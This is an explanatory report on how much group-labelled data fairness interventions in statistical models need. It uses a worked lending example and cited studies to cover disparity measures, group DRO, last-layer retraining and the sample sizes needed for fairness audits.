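# How much group-labelled data fairness interventions need

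## Group labels, fairness measures and the stages at which a model uses them

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or bail. These models find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new people. Their decisions can differ between groups. For example, a lender may approve fewer women than men, or a medical model may make more mistakes about older patients. Such a difference, on a chosen measure, is called a disparity. A fairness intervention is any change to the data, the training or the decisions that is meant to reduce a disparity.

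Measuring a disparity and reducing it both normally start from records of each person's group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for reducing bias assume complete demographic information, but many organisations lack it because of legal limits and people's reluctance to disclose it.

Suppose a lender holds records of 100,000 past applicants for personal loans but has never recorded anyone's ethnicity. 90% of the applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, an ethnic minority. The lender approved 27,000 of the 90,000 applicants in group A (30%) and 2,500 of the 10,000 in group B (25%). Real lenders are in much the same position. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lending platform that could not lawfully ask applicants for their race or gender and had to estimate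 both, largely from names.

### The group label and the outcome

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex, age, religion or disability that an organisation uses to sort people into groups when it checks for unfair treatment. A group label is the recorded value of that attribute for one person, such as "group B" in an applicant's file. Machine learning writers also use "label" for the thing a model predicts, but this report calls that the outcome. For the lender, the outcome is whether a borrower repays, and the decision is whether to approve the loan.

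The lender's records contain a decision for all 100,000 applicants, an outcome for only the 29,500 who received a loan, and no group labels. Comparing approval rates between groups requires decisions and group labels. Any measure that involves repayment also requires outcomes, which are missing for refused applicants because they had no loan to repay. Researchers can sometimes use outcomes from other sources instead. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) studied credit scores from 2003 and counted a debt as a default if it went unpaid for 90 days on any account known to the credit bureau, whichever lender had issued it.

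### Four measures of disparity

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, D is the decision (1 for approval), Y is the outcome (1 for repayment) and S is the model's score. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the lender approves.

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender misses demographic parity by five percentage points. The ratio of the two approval rates, 25% over 30%, is 0.83, which is above the commonly used cut-off of 0.8. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) traces that cut-off to a Californian employment rule of 1971. The same gap can therefore fail a test based on the difference and pass one based on the ratio. Demographic parity also doesn't depend on which applicants within each group get the loans. A lender could approve 30% of each group,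 choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B, and still satisfy the formula.

Equalised odds takes account of the outcome. It means equal true positive rates (the share of people who would repay that the lender approves) and equal false positive rates (the share of people who would default that it approves):

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

A looser version, equal opportunity, covers only the people who would repay.

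Predictive parity means that a given score carries the same chance of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, use "predictive parity" in this sense, but other authors do not. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property calibration and uses "predictive parity" for the cruder condition that the outcome is equally common in each group among people above the cut-off. A calibrated score can fail this cruder condition because the groups may have different distributions of scores above the cut-off.

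Worst-group error is the model's error in the group where that error is highest:

max over g of P(D ≠ Y | G = g)

A model's average accuracy can hide very low accuracy in one group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with groups formed from combinations of gender and hair colour. The model's accuracy was 94.8% overall and 41.1% in its worst group.

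The same lender can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose that 80% of group A and 75% of group B would repay a loan, and that 90% of approved borrowers in each group do repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 72,000 | 7,500 |
| Approved, and repay | 24,300 | 2,250 |
| Approved, and default | 2,700 | 250 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 25% |
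| True positive rate | 33.8% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 10% |
| Repayment among approved | 90% | 90% |
| Error rate | 56% | 55% |

Chouldechova's version of predictive parity holds exactly. Equalised odds fails because applicants who would repay are less likely to get a loan in group B than in group A. The worst-group error is in group A, even though group B has the lower approval rate, because the formula gives refusing someone who would have repaid the same weight as a default. Sagawa and colleagues define the measure with a general loss instead of an error rate, so a lender can give defaults more weight.

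Better modelling does not remove the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. For any group in which a share p would repay, Chouldechova shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates and PPV is the share of approved people who repay. If PPV is equal across groups and p is not, FPR and TPR cannot both be equal. Chouldechova derived this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both groups. Both findings were correct: 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended against 39% of the white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable.

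Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice affects profit. Hardt and colleagues calculated from the 2003 credit data that a lender with one cut-off for everybody would keep 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. These figures depend on their assumption that a bad loan costs the lender about four and a half times as much as missing a good one.

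### Training, validation and decision time

A model passes through three stages, and group labels can be used differently at each. During training, an algorithm fits the model's predictions to the outcomes in one part of the records. If those records have group labels, the algorithm can give extra weight to a group the model serves badly, or penalise a gap between groups.

Validation data are records that the lender holds back and uses to choose among models or settings. With group labels for these records, the lender can measure the disparity each candidate produces and pick a better one without changing how it trains any of them. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a small set of labels from volunteers may be enough for this kind of tuning. Their experiments used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for a final test. The same split would give the lender 20,000 validation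 records, about 2,000 of them from group B. The lender would know the repayment outcome for only about 500 of those 2,000.

Decision time, also called inference, is when the finished model is applied to a new person. At this stage, a group label can be an input to the model or determine which cut-off applies. A model is group-blind if it does not use the label at decision time, even if the label shaped its training. Hsu and colleagues rank interventions by how many of the stages need group data, from none to all three. Checking a group-blind model for fairness still requires some group-labelled records, because every formula above contains G.

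### Changing the data, the training or the scores

Researchers sort fairness interventions by the stage at which they act. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, divides the methods into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

Pre-processing changes the data before training. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lender Upstart, describes an example from the lending industry. The method first looks for features that reveal group membership. It then trains a correction, calculated from a person's other features, that makes the revealing feature less informative about the group while keeping some of its value for predicting repayment. Both steps need group labels, but the method doesn't need them at decision time.

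In-processing changes how the model is trained. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the error of whichever group had the highest error. At first this did not help on the celebrity photographs, because the model could fit every training record perfectly, which left no group with a high training error. When they also limited how closely the model could fit the training data, accuracy in the worst group rose from 41.1% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%. The method used a group label for every training record, and the finished model was group-blind.

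Post-processing adjusts a model's scores or cut-offs without changing the model itself. To reach demographic parity, the lender could lower the cut-off for group B until it approved 3,000 of those applicants instead of 2,500. Equalised odds is harder to reach, because one cut-off per group can rarely match both the true and the false positive rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two cut-offs per group. The lender approves applicants above the higher one, rejects those below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a set probability. Building the rule requires data that links scores, groups and outcomes. Applying it requires each new applicant's score and group label, so a lender that cannot ask for ethnicity cannot use the rule as designed.

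Post-processing is otherwise the easiest of the three to adopt. Hsu and colleagues, most of whom work at LinkedIn, note that engineers can apply it to almost any model without knowing how the model works. In-processing often has to be tailored to a particular model's mathematics, and pre-processing requires detailed knowledge of the individual features.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

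A lender's model can treat ethnic groups differently even if the lender has no record of ethnicity. Fairness through unawareness, the idea that leaving out an attribute prevents this, fails when other features correlate with that attribute. Suppose the model relies heavily on an applicant's home district and approves 32% of applicants from the North and 22% from the South, whatever their ethnicity. An ethnic group whose applicants come mostly from the South will then have a lower approval rate than one whose applicants come mostly from the North.

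| District | Approval rate | Group A applicants | Group A approvals | Group B applicants | Group B approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 32% | 72,000 | 23,040 | 3,000 | 960 |
| South | 22% | 18,000 | 3,960 | 7,000 | 1,540 |
| Total | | 90,000 | 27,000 (30%) | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) |

People from different groups who live in the same area have the same chance of a loan, but the gap between the groups is still five points. The gap comes entirely from where people live, and it would be zero if 80% of group B lived in the North, as 80% of group A do.

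District is a proxy here, meaning information from which someone could estimate a group label. It is a fairly weak proxy because only 28% of applicants from the South belong to group B. Sharma proposes judging a proxy by how much more common a value is inside the group than outside it. In this case, 70% of applicants in group B come from the South, compared with 20% of other applicants, a ratio of 3.5. A simpler rule would flag a feature only if at least 95% of the people with some value belonged to the group. For a group as small as B, that would require a ratio of at least 171, which almost no feature would reach.

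The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that many features, each barely related to a sensitive attribute, can together predict it accurately, so a model trained without the attribute may still make essentially the same decisions. Besse and colleagues tested this on a US census dataset of about 48,000 people, which researchers often use as a stand-in for credit data, by predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing gender from the inputs of three kinds of model barely changed the disparity between men and women or the accuracy. They also tried changing only a person's recorded gender to see whether the decision changed, a test that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination. The test detected no discrimination, because the other columns still contained information about gender.

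By contrast, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that a model without the sensitive attribute did better than explicit fairness interventions. However, the lending data were synthetic, and the paper suggests that the attribute may have been less closely tied to the other features than it is in real life. The two results are compatible because how much deleting the attribute achieves depends on the strength of its proxies. A lender needs at least some group labels, or good estimates of them, to measure that strength in its own data.

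Deleting group labels can also create errors. Coots and colleagues trained a model without race or gender on the same information the lending platform used, covering about 80,000 loans. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, which is a failure of predictive parity. The platform's returns fitted that pattern. It earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, and 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other main groups. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, though US fair lending law forbids it. The correction would help women and take away an advantage from Black borrowers, so using group labels does not always favour the group a lender is worried about.

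### What the lender has to find out

The invented lender has a five-point gap that it has not yet been able to detect, and leaving ethnicity out of its files has not prevented that gap. Can the lender measure the gap? Can it reduce the gap, and would that take group labels in training, in validation or at decision time? Would each of these tasks need a few hundred group labels from volunteers, several thousand, or one for every applicant?

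## Which interventions each level of group data allows

An organisation can hold group labels for nobody, for its validation data only, for its training and validation data, or for both of these and every new person it decides about. Hsu and colleagues prefer the levels that need fewer labels. The table shows what each level would require of the lender if it used 60,000 of its records for training and 20,000 for validation.

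| Group labels available | People the lender would label | Methods this level adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Training for accuracy, or for calibration across all applicants; searching for badly served applicants without knowing their groups |
| Validation data | Up to 20,000 past applicants | Choosing settings by worst-group error; fitting a small correction to the scores; retraining a network's last layer |
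| Training and validation data | Up to 80,000 past applicants | Reweighting; fairness penalties and constraints; group distributionally robust optimisation; corrections based on a person's estimated group |
| Training and validation data, and decision time | The same 80,000 and every new applicant | The group label as an input to the model; separate cut-offs; separate calibrators |

Each level also allows the methods in the rows above it. Some methods in the last row need no labels in the training data. For example, the lender could use its 20,000 validation records to set a separate cut-off for each ethnic group, but it would then have to ask every new applicant for their ethnicity. Hsu and colleagues consider this a heavier requirement than labelling the training data. At every level, checking the finished model requires labels for some of the 20,000 test records.

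### Separate cut-offs for each group

Suppose the lender's model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the lender approves everyone who scores 70 or more, which produces the approval rates of 30% in group A and 25% in group B. To close the gap, the lender uses past applicants whose scores and groups it knows to calculate what share of each group reaches each possible cut-off. It then picks a cut-off for each group so that the shares are equal. If another 500 applicants in group B score between 66 and 69, lowering group B's cut-off to 66 raises its approval rate to 30%, the same as group A's.

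Other pairs of cut-offs would also work. The lender could raise group A's cut-off until only 22,500 of its applicants qualified. Both groups would then have a 25% approval rate, but 4,500 people who now get loans would be refused. If the lender can afford only 29,500 loans, it could approve 29.5% of each group, which would move 450 loans from group A to group B.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds lead to different rules. Suppose 80% of group B applicants who score between 66 and 69 would repay, and a default costs the lender 4.5 times what it earns on a good loan. The last column shows the profit the lender gives up, as a multiple of what it earns on one good loan.

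| Rule | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Cost in good loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 70 or more | 30% | 33.8% | 15% | |
| Group B: 70 or more | 25% | 30% | 10% | |
| Group B: 67 or more | 28.5% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 35 |
| Group B: 66 or more | 30% | 35.3% | 14% | 50 |
| Group B: 70 or more, plus a random 5.5% of the rest | 29.1% | 33.9% | 15% | 270 |

A cut-off of 67 achieves equal opportunity almost exactly. The cut-off of 66 that achieves demographic parity overshoots equal opportunity, and people who would repay are now more likely to get a loan in group B than in group A. Demographic parity can also err in the other direction. In the example in Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, it left fewer qualified people with loans in the blue group than in the orange one.

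No single cut-off for group B matches both of group A's rates. The score separates good borrowers from bad ones better in group B, so the lender can only equalise the odds by selecting borrowers less accurately there. Under the lottery in the last row, the lender lends to some people with very low scores while refusing most who score 69. Hardt and colleagues show that the best result under equalised odds always depends on the group for which the score works worst. They see this as an incentive to collect better information about that group.

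The lender can find the cut-off of 66 from scores and group labels alone, but the cut-off of 67 also depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender does not know.

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is close to the best possible prediction, cut-offs applied to it come close to the best possible fair rule. A lender with such a score therefore has little to gain from retraining the model. However, the best possible prediction in their theorem uses the group label as an input.

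The lender could not learn from more group labels whether a gap deserves correction. Hardt and colleagues constructed two hypothetical populations. In one, the best score relies partly on a proxy for the group, such as the language someone speaks at home, while in the other it relies on a feature that directly determines repayment, such as wealth. Scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both, so no test based on only those three can distinguish the populations.

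A lender can't apply separate cut-offs without knowing new applicants' groups. Under the equal-opportunity rule, someone who scores 67 should get a loan only if they belong to group B. A single lower cut-off doesn't help either. If 4,500 applicants in group A also score between 66 and 69, lowering the cut-off to 66 for everyone raises the approval rates to 35% and 30%, which leaves the gap at five points.

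### A separate calibrator for each group

Predictive parity requires a different correction. Hsu and colleagues fit a calibrator for each group, which converts a score into a probability of repayment. They first tune the model for accuracy and use it to score the validation records. Then they use isotonic regression to fit a curve for each group that follows the observed repayment rate as closely as possible without ever falling as the score rises. At decision time, the person's group determines which curve applies. If borrowers who score 75 repay 88% of the time in group A and 91% in group B, the calibrators convert that score into those two probabilities.

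The lender would have to fit group B's curve to about 500 repayment outcomes, all from people who scored 70 or more. The curve would be rough, and it would not cover the scores just below the cut-off, where the lender might want to start lending.

### The cost of deciding without the group label

A lender that knows only a new applicant's district can still close the gap in approval rates between the two ethnic groups. It currently approves 32% of applicants from the North and 22% from the South. If it approved 29.5% from each district, both ethnic groups would also be approved at 29.5%. This would move 1,875 loans from North to South, of which 1,350 would go to people in group A. With group labels, the lender could reach the same approval rates for both groups by moving only 450 loans. The other changes are needed only because the lender doesn't know who is in group B, and many of them replace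 a better borrower with a worse one.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, analyse this cost in general. They write a disparity as an average over all applicants:

gap = average of φ × D

D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and φ measures how much approving a particular person changes the gap. For demographic parity between groups A and B,

φ(x) = (P(B | x) − P(B)) / (P(A) × P(B))

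where P(B | x) is the chance that someone with features x belongs to group B. For the lender, φ is 2 for an applicant from the South and −0.67 for one from the North. If the lender knows the applicant's group, P(B | x) is either 1 or 0, and φ becomes 10 for group B and −1.11 for group A. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) treats the group-aware problem in the same way, as the special case in which the estimated probability is always 0 or 1. An extra loan to someone known to be in group B therefore does five times as much to close the gap as an extra loan in the South.

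If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the most accurate rule that meets a fairness limit is to approve an applicant when

2η(x) − 1 > λφ(x)

where η is the chance of repayment and λ is the strength of the correction. With λ = 0, this means approving anyone more likely than not to repay. As the allowed gap shrinks, λ has to grow. The cheapest decisions to change are those about borderline applicants whose features reveal their group well. After those, a group-blind lender has to change decisions about clearer cases and about people whose group it can barely guess.

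Hou and Zhang prove for equal opportunity that the size of λ never exceeds 1 when the lender knows the group. Without the label, it can grow in proportion to 1/α, where α is the allowed gap, so reducing α from 20 points to 5 can quadruple it. The lender also has to estimate P(B | x), and λ multiplies any error in that estimate. They also prove that if α is too small for the amount of data, there are populations in which every method that guarantees a gap of at most α loses a fixed amount of accuracy.

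They also propose a group-blind method. It uses one labelled dataset to estimate η and φ, and a second to find the smallest correction that brings the measured gap safely below the limit. The method then needs no group labels for new applicants. In their main simulation, they used 1,000 records for each step and repeated the process 100 times. The population was synthetic, so they could also calculate the error of the best possible rule.

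| Allowed gap in true positive rates | Group-blind error | Best possible, blind | Group-aware error | Best possible, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25.3% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| 14 points | 28.6% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| 8 points | 31.2% | 26.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

As the limit tightened from 20 points to 8, the group-blind error rose by 5.9 points and the group-aware error by 1.3. The error of the best possible group-blind rule rose by 4.6 points, so most of the group-blind increase would remain even with unlimited data.

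Going without the group label can reduce accuracy much less on real data. On the US census dataset, error in Hou and Zhang's experiment stayed between 15.0% and 15.1% with and without the gender label, for allowed gaps from 10 points down to 4. A likely reason is that the other columns predict gender well, as Besse and colleagues found when they deleted the gender column. The starting gap also seems to have been smaller than in the simulation. A lender should therefore expect a group-blind model to lose the most accuracy when the gap to be closed is large and the model's features predict group membership poorly.

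### Weights, penalties and constraints in training

A lender that can label its training records but not its new applicants can build the correction into the model. The simplest way is reweighting. Reweighting multiplies each record's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the outcome, by a weight. The weight is commonly one divided by the group's share of the records:

minimise the average of w_g × loss, with w_g = 1 / P(G = g)

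The lender knows the outcome for 27,000 borrowers in group A and 2,500 in group B, so each borrower in group B would count 10.8 times as much as one in group A. This weighting pushes the model to predict well in both groups, but it doesn't necessarily make their approval rates more similar.

Weights that depend on both group and outcome can target a gap directly. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives weights under which the model with the smallest weighted error is also the most accurate within a fairness limit. Each defaulter gets the weight c + Q and each repayer gets 1 − c − Q, where c reflects the cost of a bad loan and Q is the correction for that person's group. Minimising the weighted error then means approving anyone whose chance of repayment exceeds c + Q. With defaults 4.5 times as costly as missed good loans, c is 0.82, and a Q of −0.03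 for group B would lower that group's cut-off from 82% to 79%. In this simple form, the model takes the group label as an input, so the weights reproduce separate cut-offs and likewise require the label at decision time.

A fairness penalty adds the disparity to the quantity that training minimises:

minimise average loss + γ × disparity

With γ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger γ trades more accuracy for a smaller disparity. Hsu and colleagues use the largest calibration error in any group as the disparity. A constraint fixes the limit instead:

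minimise average loss, subject to disparity ≤ α

Approval rates jump whenever someone's score crosses the cut-off, which makes them hard for training algorithms to handle. Researchers therefore often limit a smoother quantity, such as the covariance between group labels and scores. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) caps the share of the variation in predictions that group membership explains when outcomes are continuous, and adds a penalty based on correlations when outcomes are yes-or-no.

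Hsu and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict how strong a penalty must be to have a given effect. A constraint sets an explicit target, but a model that meets it on past records can miss it on new people. Score corrections have the same problem. In Hou and Zhang's group-blind simulation with an allowed gap of 8 points, an earlier method's gap averaged 9.7 points and exceeded 20 in about one run in twenty. Their own method aims below the limit, and its gap averaged 4.3 points and exceeded 9.1 in about one run in twenty.

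The older constraints have performed fairly well against newer methods. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compares a new method with Zafar's covariance constraint on the US census data, after randomly switching the recorded sex in 20% of the training records. The two methods did not differ significantly on either measure of fairness over 100 runs.

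### Minimising the largest group loss

Reweighting fixes each group's influence before training starts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts it during training, with the aim of finding the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

minimise, over models, the maximum over g of the average loss in group g

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for every group. At each step it draws a training record, raises the weight of that record's group (by more if the loss is high), and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the model to fit the record, in proportion to the group's weight. A badly served group gains influence until another group is served worse. The procedure adds less than 5% to the running time.

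Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with reweighting on three datasets. For the first, Waterbirds, the researchers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The second dataset contains the celebrity photographs. In the third, MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence in a pair contradicts the other, and models tend to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

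| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting gave most of the benefit on the image data but made results worse on the sentence data, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group and so worsened performance on the others. For simple models such as logistic regression, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights would do as well as group DRO, though finding those weights is no easier than running group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

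Small groups need extra protection because a model's accuracy on them falls more between training and new data. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. For the lender, this term would be 3.3 times as large for group B as for group A. On Waterbirds, adding the term raised accuracy in the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%.

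These gains date from 2019, and later papers add cautions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that low training loss in minority groups does not guarantee accuracy on new data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the make-up of the minority group between training and testing. On Waterbirds, most existing methods then lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, a method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own on the original test fell by about 34.7%. A lender could see a similar loss if its labelled members of group B differ from future applicants in that group.

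Group DRO is also designed for a different goal than closing an approval gap. The lender's error rate is highest in group A, so a version that counted all errors equally would start by giving that group more weight.

### Choosing among models with labelled validation data

If the lender has group labels only for its validation data, it might train 20 versions of the model with different settings and keep the one with the lowest worst-group error. Hsu and colleagues select models this way, using calibration error. The lender would then prefer a model with calibration errors of 3% in group A and 4% in group B to one with 1% and 6%, even if group A is larger and the second model is therefore better on average. If all 20 versions serve group B badly, choosing among them achieves little.

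Hsu and colleagues also use validation labels to fit a small correction. They train a second model whose only input is the first model's score, with a loss that emphasises the worst group. The lender could then apply this correction to new applicants without knowing their groups.

Many methods that train without group labels still use group-labelled validation data to choose their settings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that virtually every method in this field does so. One of them, Just Train Twice, finds the training records that a first model gets wrong and uses them to train a second. It reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs, against 46.9% for ordinary training. Because it used labelled validation data to choose its settings, an organisation with no labels should not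 expect the same result.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has labelled validation data should train on it too. A neural network converts an input x into a list of features h(x), and its last layer combines them into a prediction:

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here w holds one weight per feature, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. Their method keeps h and replaces w and b:

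1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Form groups in the validation data from each combination of sensitive attribute and outcome. Keep every record in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to this balanced set, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
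4. Repeat with ten different random samples and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
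|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Celebrity photographs | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Group labels for the validation data alone worked about as well as labels for all the training data, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was three points better. This is because an ordinary network already learns the features it needs but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in the bird photographs with plain grey. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so it must have learned to recognise the birds.

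Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the gain on Waterbirds and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones did, so a model could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. They artificially added patches to some cancerous images, then retrained the last layer with only 240 validation images, 60 from each combination of lesion type and patch presence.

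| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancerous, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The method found many more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. Heat maps suggested that the network still responded to the patches in some images. Some individual features reacted to both lesions and patches, and new weights in the last layer cannot separate the two. Le and colleagues caution that the heat maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not carry over to other data.

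*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state of the art for improving group robustness and builds its own method on it.

The method would work for the lender only if its model were a neural network, but Hsu and colleagues found that boosted decision trees did better than neural networks on tabular data like the lender's. The lender would also have few records. Only about 50 of the group B borrowers in its validation data defaulted, so a set balanced by group and outcome would contain only about 200 people.

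## How many labelled people it takes to measure a disparity

Suppose the lender picks 500 past applicants at random and asks for their ethnicity, and all of them answer. About 50 will belong to group B. The lender approved 25% of that group, so it should find 12 or 13 approvals among the 50, but it could easily find 10 or 15 by chance. With 15 approvals, group B's approval rate in the sample is 30% and the gap disappears. With 10, the rate is 20% and the gap is ten points, twice its true size.

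### An audit as a statistical test

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) treats an audit as a test that distinguishes a real disparity from chance variation in the sample. The auditor chooses three numbers in advance. The tolerated disparity is the largest gap the auditor would accept, which may be zero. The false alarm rate is the chance of declaring a disparity when the true gap is within that tolerance, and 5% is a common choice. Power is the chance of detecting a disparity of a given size if it exists, and auditors often aim for 80%.

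These choices determine how many labels the audit needs. In a sample of n people from one group, the approval rate varies around its true value M with variance M(1 − M)/n. If σ² stands for M(1 − M), it equals 0.21 for group A and 0.1875 for group B. The two groups' samples are independent, so their variances add up:

SE² = σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. In a large sample, the measured gap follows a normal distribution. The auditor declares a disparity if the measured gap exceeds the tolerance, U_tol, by more than 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of τ will clear that bar 80% of the time if it lies a further 0.84 standard errors above it:

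τ − U_tol = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

If a fraction p of the n labelled people come from group A, solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A²/p + σ_B²/(1 − p)) / (τ − U_tol)²

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many labels, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Tolerating some disparity also raises the number. A lender that tolerates a two-point gap needs 2.8 times as many labels to detect a five-point gap as a lender that tolerates none.

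Singh and colleagues describe a one-sided test, which detects a disadvantage to one particular group. For a 5% false alarm rate, the critical value for such a test is 1.64, but their formula uses 1.96, which is the value for a two-sided test that detects a gap in either direction. Using 1.96 in a one-sided test lowers the false alarm rate to 2.5% and raises the number of labels needed by about 27%. A lender that doesn't know which group is worse off would want the two-sided value anyway.

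### The best split between groups, and why the lender cannot use it

The number of labels is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its σ:

p = σ_A / (σ_A + σ_B)

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (σ_A + σ_B) / (τ − U_tol))²

Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation. For the lender, σ is 0.458 in group A and 0.433 in group B, so the best split is nearly equal, even though group A is nine times as large. With zero tolerance, the lender would need about 2,490 labels to detect its five-point gap.

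| How the lender picks people | Labels needed | Of these, in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Best split between the groups | 2,490 | 1,210 |
| At random, with group B at 10% of applicants | 6,620 | 660 |
| At random, if group B were 1% of applicants | 59,500 | 595 |

The lender doesn't know in advance who belongs to group B, so to find 1,210 members it would have to ask roughly 12,100 random applicants which group they belong to, nearly twice as many as the random sample requires. The best split suits an outside auditor who can recruit people from each group but has to pay for every prediction or outcome, the situation Singh and colleagues mainly have in mind. The lender already has the decisions but has to pay to find out people's groups.

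In a random sample, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. The lender needs roughly 600 to 660 members of group B whether they make up 10% of applicants or 1%, and the total sample size is that number divided by group B's share of applicants.

The formula assumes that the sample is a negligible part of the population. If the lender only wants to know how it treated these particular 100,000 applicants, the random samples can shrink to about 6,200 and 37,300. It needs the full sample sizes to judge how its rule will treat future applicants.

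Smaller samples can still reveal large gaps. The next table applies the same formula to random samples of various sizes, with group A's approval rate at 30%.

| Labels | Of these, in group B | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 12% | 15 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 34% | 9 points |
| 6,620 | 662 | 80% | 5 points |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | over 99% | 3 points |

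A few hundred labels would therefore miss the lender's gap about seven times in eight. The 20,000 validation records from the previous section would be more than enough to detect it.

Failing to detect a gap is weak evidence that none exists. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing itself might reverse the test and have to show that the gap is below a limit. If both groups really had a 30% approval rate, the lender would need about 7,300 random labels to show that group B's rate was less than five points lower.

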